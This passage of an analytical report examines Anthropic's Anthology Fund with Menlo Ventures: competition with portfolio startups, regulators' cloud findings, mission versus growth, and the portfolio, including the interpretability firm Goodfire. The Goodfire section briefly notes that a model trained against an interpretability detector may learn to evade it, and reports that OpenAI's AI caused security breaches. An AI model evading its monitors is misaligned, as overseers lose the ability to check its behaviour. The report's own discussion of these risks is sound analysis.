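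Startups can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to competition. On 12 June 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic had suspended customers' access to its latest models three days after release, following a government order. A startup that already had a second model working would have been better placed, regardless of who its investors were.

### Competing with the companies a fund has backed

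The Anthology Fund's first group of companies, which Menlo announced in December 2024, included All Hands AI. Menlo Ventures' *Unveiling the First Cohort of Anthology Fund-Backed AI Startups* (2024) describes it as an open-source platform for autonomous software engineering. Anthropic launched Claude Code, its own tool for such work, in 2025. The Decoder reports that Claude Code later passed Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot in revenue. Anthropic staff demonstrated Claude Code to Anthology founders at the first Anthology Day.

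The overlap does not show that Anthropic used anything it learned through the fund. All Hands publishes its code, so a competitor could study it without inside access, and every large developer could see by 2025 that programmers would pay for such tools. OpenAI's fund similarly backed Cursor before OpenAI built Codex, which competes for the same programmers. The research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that cutting off Cursor would strengthen Codex and turn access to models into a competitive weapon. The December agreement makes this seem less likely to have been OpenAI's main motive, because it gave OpenAI's best models to a direct competitor of Codex.

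Deedy Das, a Menlo partner, has advice for founders in this position. According to TBPN Digest's *Deedy Das on the Anthology Fund, competing with AI labs* (2025), Das suggests starting in markets worth about $50 million in revenue, which are too small to interest a company of Anthropic's size, and then growing past the point where a developer would consider entering. The first half is sensible. The second is harder to rely on, because a startup that succeeds also proves that its market is worth entering. By June 2026 Anthropic had added legal and finance features aimed at startups such as Harvey and Rogo, as Shopifreaks' *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (2026) relates from The Information's reporting. (Harvey's link is to OpenAI's fund, so in that case Anthropic was competing with a rival's investment.)

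Developers can also limit what customers build. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it quietly reduced the model's performance on tasks related to building AI software and hardware. After complaints, it agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model. Anthropic said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries and rival developers from copying its technology, but some developers suspected that it wanted to keep the best technology for its own products. Outsiders can't easily test that suspicion. AI infrastructure startups, which the Anthology Fund seeks out, have the most reason to worry about it.

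### What regulators found

The two main official inquiries looked at cloud companies, not at the Anthology Fund or startup credits for AI models. The cloud companies' contracts have some of the same features.

The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In these partnerships, the AI developers received money from a supplier, and the contracts required them to spend a large part of it on the investor's own cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". According to press reports the staff compiled, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. The spending commitment came first on one cloud company's internal list of reasons for its partnership.

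The staff concluded that such partnerships could make it harder to change cloud provider, for contractual and technical reasons. They also found that investors got sensitive information, including customer usage and revenue figures, which the investors might use to develop competing products. Lina Khan, then the commission's chair, said in the FTC's announcement that the report showed how these partnerships "can create lock-in". The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and they cautioned against applying their analysis to all such partnerships.

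No announced term requires Anthology companies to spend their investment on Claude, so the strongest tie described in the FTC's report appears to be absent. The report's concerns about sensitive information and the technical difficulty of switching suppliers apply more easily to these companies.

The *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year. Fees for moving data out and differences between the providers' systems tie many customers to their first provider. The CMA decided that agreements to spend a minimum amount were not harming competition in their current form, because rivals could profitably compete against them. It reached a similar view on credits "at present", but warned that harm could follow if their value grew or their scope changed.

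Cloud switching rates are probably a poor guide to how often companies switch models. A company that changes cloud provider may have to move years of stored data, while one that changes models mostly has to rewrite and test software. The CMA's finding on credits is more relevant, though it concerned harm to smaller providers that cannot match the largest companies' offers. Few smaller model developers could afford to match the $500,000 that Anthropic has since offered Y Combinator startups, even if every startup that accepted it remained free to switch to another developer.

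The inquiry group recommended investigations that could have led to binding rules for Microsoft and Amazon. The CMA's board later chose not to prioritise the investigations, citing changes both companies had made to data fees and compatibility, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*.

### Where the disagreement lies

Whether the Anthology Fund ties startups to Anthropic depends largely on contracts that nobody outside the companies has seen. Menlo's public terms do not require exclusivity. A private clause that required a startup to prefer Claude, or gave Anthropic a say in the startup's sale, would greatly strengthen the case that the fund does so.

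The cost of switching is easier to study. If startups that have changed models reported how many weeks of engineering it took, outsiders could replace the invented $75,000 with a real figure. Coding agents may already be lowering this cost, since they can do much of the rewriting of prompts and tests. Credits received in a small company's first year could decide its supplier for much of its life if switching takes months, but they would lock in few startups for long if it takes days.

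The use of confidential information is the hardest point to check and may matter most to founders. A startup can change models after its supplier copies its product, but that won't undo the harm. Menlo's descriptions of the fund mention no rule to stop Anthropic staff who advise founders from working on competing products. Until Anthropic adopts one, a founder would be wise to treat an Anthology event as a meeting with a possible competitor.

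## What the Anthology Fund shows about Anthropic's mission and growth

Anthropic calls itself an AI safety and research company, and it also sells Claude to as many businesses as it can. Observers disagree about whether these sales help its safety work or crowd it out. The Anthology Fund may not be much evidence about Anthropic, because it is small and another firm finances it. It still seems relevant to the disagreement, since safety tools are one of its five stated areas and Anthropic lends it a name and staff.

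### Growth as a way to pay for safety

The argument for growth is that researchers who want to study the most capable models need access to them, and customers can supply the billions of dollars that building such models costs. A company with many customers may also influence how the rest of the industry behaves.

Customers do seem to be paying. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the registration document that Anthropic filed in October before listing its shares. It reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If so, revenue has covered most of what the company has spent, including on safety research. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reprinted, Dario Amodei said one lesson of running a business was that "it's better to make money than just to lose money."

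It is harder to tell how much of the money goes to safety. When Anthropic raised $30 billion earlier in 2026, it said the money would fund frontier research, product development and infrastructure. In a statement published by the Singaporean state investor GIC, Anthropic said the next round would help it meet demand, "stay at the research frontier" and bring Claude to more workplaces. Neither list mentions safety, though "research" may well include it in both cases.

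Anthropic's legal form gives the argument some support. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters, through a share that carries no right to profits. An investor like Menlo therefore can't outvote them to demand higher profits. But the directors' duty to balance these interests doesn't specify how much profit they should give up for safety, so a board could choose to give up very little.

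At the fund's first Anthology Day, according to Menlo Ventures, a speaker from Anthropic explained how the Model Context Protocol, its standard for connecting models to outside tools, had spread to OpenAI and Google. This is a small sign that Anthropic can get rivals to adopt something it designed. But the protocol made AI more useful, so its spread doesn't show whether rivals would as readily copy a safety measure that cost them money.

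### Growth as a source of pressure

Mowshowitz finds the S-1 less reassuring. In this reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment (getting AI systems to act as intended) as an ordinary engineering problem. Its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. It tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and a company that believes that has little room to slow down. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will adopt the rest of a plan called Pacing the Frontier only if the whole industry does.

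*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning to investors that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the filing gives this danger too little emphasis, and that Anthropic also plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. On this reading, the S-1 is better evidence of what Anthropic thinks investors want to hear than of what it would do if safety and revenue conflicted.

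Other critics look at timing and motive. The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic confidentially filed its draft S-1 on 1 June 2026 and published a case for pausing AI development three days later. The case for a pause also reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's own software. In a passage reproduced on Molly White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, the writer accepts that Anthropic's fear of superintelligence is sincere, but argues that the company sees itself as the only one worried enough, and that this "excuses decision after decision". Sincerity doesn't answer that criticism, because a company sure of its good intentions may find it easier to justify each step towards growth.

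These critics all write about Anthropic in general and don't discuss the Anthology Fund, but they could cite the fund's own materials. On its launch page, Menlo Ventures asked for infrastructure companies that would advance the use of Claude and other models, "accelerating their adoption and capabilities". It also wanted safety tools to be "scalable, profitable". AIwire's *Menlo Ventures Announces Cohort Backed by $100M Anthology Fund* (2024) quotes Alex Albert, then Anthropic's head of developer relations, calling the fund a "powerful flywheel" for working closely with developers who build on Claude. Das's October 2025 list of what the fund was looking for no longer included safety as a separate item. It named exceptional early founders, startups with a strategic partnership with Anthropic, and new uses of Claude.

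### Whose priorities the portfolio reflects

Menlo supplies the money and expects a return, so the fund's investments mainly show what Menlo thinks will make money. A fund like this can hardly support safety work that has no paying customers, however much Anthropic might value it. Menlo said in April 2025 that the partnership aimed to back the best entrepreneurs and to invest faster than its usual funds allow, which are both ordinary aims for a venture firm.

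Anthropic still has a role in the fund. Menlo has described Anthology as a fund "which we co-lead with Anthropic", and some of its investments are meant to be of "strategic benefit to Anthropic", which could equally describe a safety company or a large customer. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic proposes investments or can veto them, so they can infer only that it was willing to have its name associated with the portfolio. Even that limited inference is reason enough to count the investments.

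### What the portfolio companies make

Menlo's announcements between December 2024 and June 2026 name 21 companies as Anthology investments. An unofficial directory, Clera's *Anthology Fund*, adds Medra, Delphi and Composite. The table sorts all 24 by main product.

| Main product | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling AI models | Goodfire | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | Astrix, Composite | 2 |
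| Building models, or supplying those who do | Mercor, Turing, Ndea, Prime Intellect | 4 |
| Tools for software developers | All Hands, OpenRouter, Clerk, Graphite | 4 |
| Finance, compliance and other business software | Accordance, Abacus, Crosswise, Fintool, WisdomAI, BeHeard | 6 |
| Health and life sciences | Brellium, New Lantern, Chai Discovery, Medra | 4 |
| Consumer products and personal productivity | Alma, Wispr Flow, Delphi | 3 |

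One company in 24, or about 4%, works mainly on AI safety. Astrix is the most doubtful exclusion because it secures "non-human identities", the accounts and keys that software, including AI agents, uses to reach other software. Counting both cybersecurity companies would raise the total to three in 24, or 12.5%. Crosswise helps banks comply with regulations and Brellium checks medical records. Both reduce risk, but neither focuses on the safety of AI models.

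The named companies are well under half of the 60 or more that Menlo has backed, and they may not be representative. Menlo Ventures described eight other companies in the first cohort without naming them, including a medical scribe, a personal style companion and an AI clone platform (possibly Delphi). The closest to safety was a company working on code security and compliance. For safety, one of five areas, to make up an equal fifth of a 60-company portfolio, 11 of the 36 unnamed companies would have to work on it. That seems unlikely, as both partners would have had good reason to publicise safety companies.

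Four of the 24 companies help to build more capable models. Mercor recruits experts to train them, Turing supplies AI labs with talent and data, Prime Intellect provides computing power, and Ndea is a research lab. The fund has backed only one known company that tries to understand models. This imbalance is the best evidence in the portfolio for the claim that growth speeds up AI development, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic because other AI investors invest in the same kinds of company. A proper comparison would need the share of safety companies in similar funds with no tie to Anthropic. If that share were 1%, Anthology's 4% could count as a tilt towards safety, although a single company is too few to establish one.

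### Goodfire

Goodfire is the one clear safety company, and also the one in which Anthropic invested its own money. Eric Ho, Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam founded it in 2024. It works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, which is normally a mass of numbers that even its developers can't read. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept or a behaviour, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see how the model's output changes. Goodfire's first platform, Ember, let customers do this with various developers' models.

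Anthology invested in Goodfire's seed round alongside Lightspeed Venture Partners. In April 2025, Menlo led Goodfire's $50 million Series A, and Das joined the board. Goodfire was the first Anthology company to "graduate" to a full investment from Menlo. Two days before the Series A, Menlo had reported that its first graduate received $15 million. Most of the fund's initial investments were below $1.5 million.

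Anthropic invested a reported $1 million in Goodfire's $50 million Series A. Accounts differ on whether it invested directly or through the Anthology Fund. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* describes the investment as Anthropic's first in a startup and reports that it came through the fund. But Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) calls it Anthropic's "first direct investment into another company", and Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic itself among the investors.

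Anthropic almost certainly made the investment directly. Two parties to the deal describe it that way, and the Anthology Fund holds Menlo's money. AIM Research's version also conflicts with its own claim that this was Anthropic's first investment. Anthology had already backed 18 companies by the end of 2024, so if its investments counted as Anthropic's, this one could not have been the first. AIM Research most likely conflated the fund's seed investment with Anthropic's later one. The $1 million figure comes from AIM Research, and neither Menlo nor Goodfire gives an amount.

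Amodei said at the time that mechanistic interpretability was "among the best bets" for making AI models understandable and steerable. Anthropic supplied only about 2% of the round, while its partner Menlo, which has no safety mission, apparently invested 15 times as much.

Goodfire raised another $150 million in 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, five times the figure AIM Research gives for the year before. B Capital led the round and Menlo took part. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* does not name Anthropic among the investors, though its list ends with "and others". By then Goodfire had used interpretability in training to halve the rate at which a language model made things up. It had also found a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model that the company Prima Mente built.

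Those results make even Goodfire slightly hard to classify as a safety company. Finding biomarkers is useful science, but it does not make AI safer. Interpretability can also improve a commercial model, and using it in training is risky because if developers train a model until a detector finds nothing wrong, the model may have learned to evade the detector. Still, Goodfire's stated mission is to let people debug AI systems and specify how they behave, which most definitions of AI safety would include.

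The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined Goodfire. The two companies discussed both a partnership and a purchase.

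A sale at that price would make Goodfire an excellent investment. If the $250 million valuation included the new money, and the 2026 round was the only later dilution, Menlo's $15 million would be worth about $260 million, slightly more than the whole Anthology Fund has reportedly invested. This suggests that safety research can be very profitable when a large developer urgently needs it, which supports the view that mission and growth can go together. It is harder to say whether a sale would be good for Anthropic. OpenAI's models might become safer, but OpenAI would own Goodfire's tools and could stop supplying them to everyone else.

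### The fund beside Anthropic's other commitments

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is about $183 million a day. The table shows how long Anthropic took to earn several sums from customers.

| Commitment | Amount | Whose money | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in Goodfire | $1 million, reportedly | Anthropic | 8 minutes |
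| Claude credits for 60 Anthology companies, at $25,000 each | $1.5 million | Anthropic, at list price | 12 minutes |
| Claude Partner Network | $100 million | Anthropic | 13 hours |
| Anthology Fund's reported investments | $250 million | Menlo | 1.4 days |
| Services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs | $1.5 billion | Anthropic and its partners | 8 days |

The Claude Partner Network supports firms that help other businesses adopt Claude, and the services company does similar work itself. Both exist to sell more Claude, and Anthropic's commitment to the network is 67 times the value of the Anthology credits. Either one is better evidence than the fund of how hard Anthropic is pursuing growth.

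Twelve minutes of revenue is also too little to show whether Anthropic is neglecting or honouring its safety mission. The share of its staff and computing power devoted to safety would be far better evidence, as would a case in which it delayed a profitable model. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced in October 2026, may also be a fairer test than the Anthology Fund. If it pays for safety work that no venture investor would fund, Anthropic will be giving up money for its mission, which the Anthology Fund has hardly ever required it to do.
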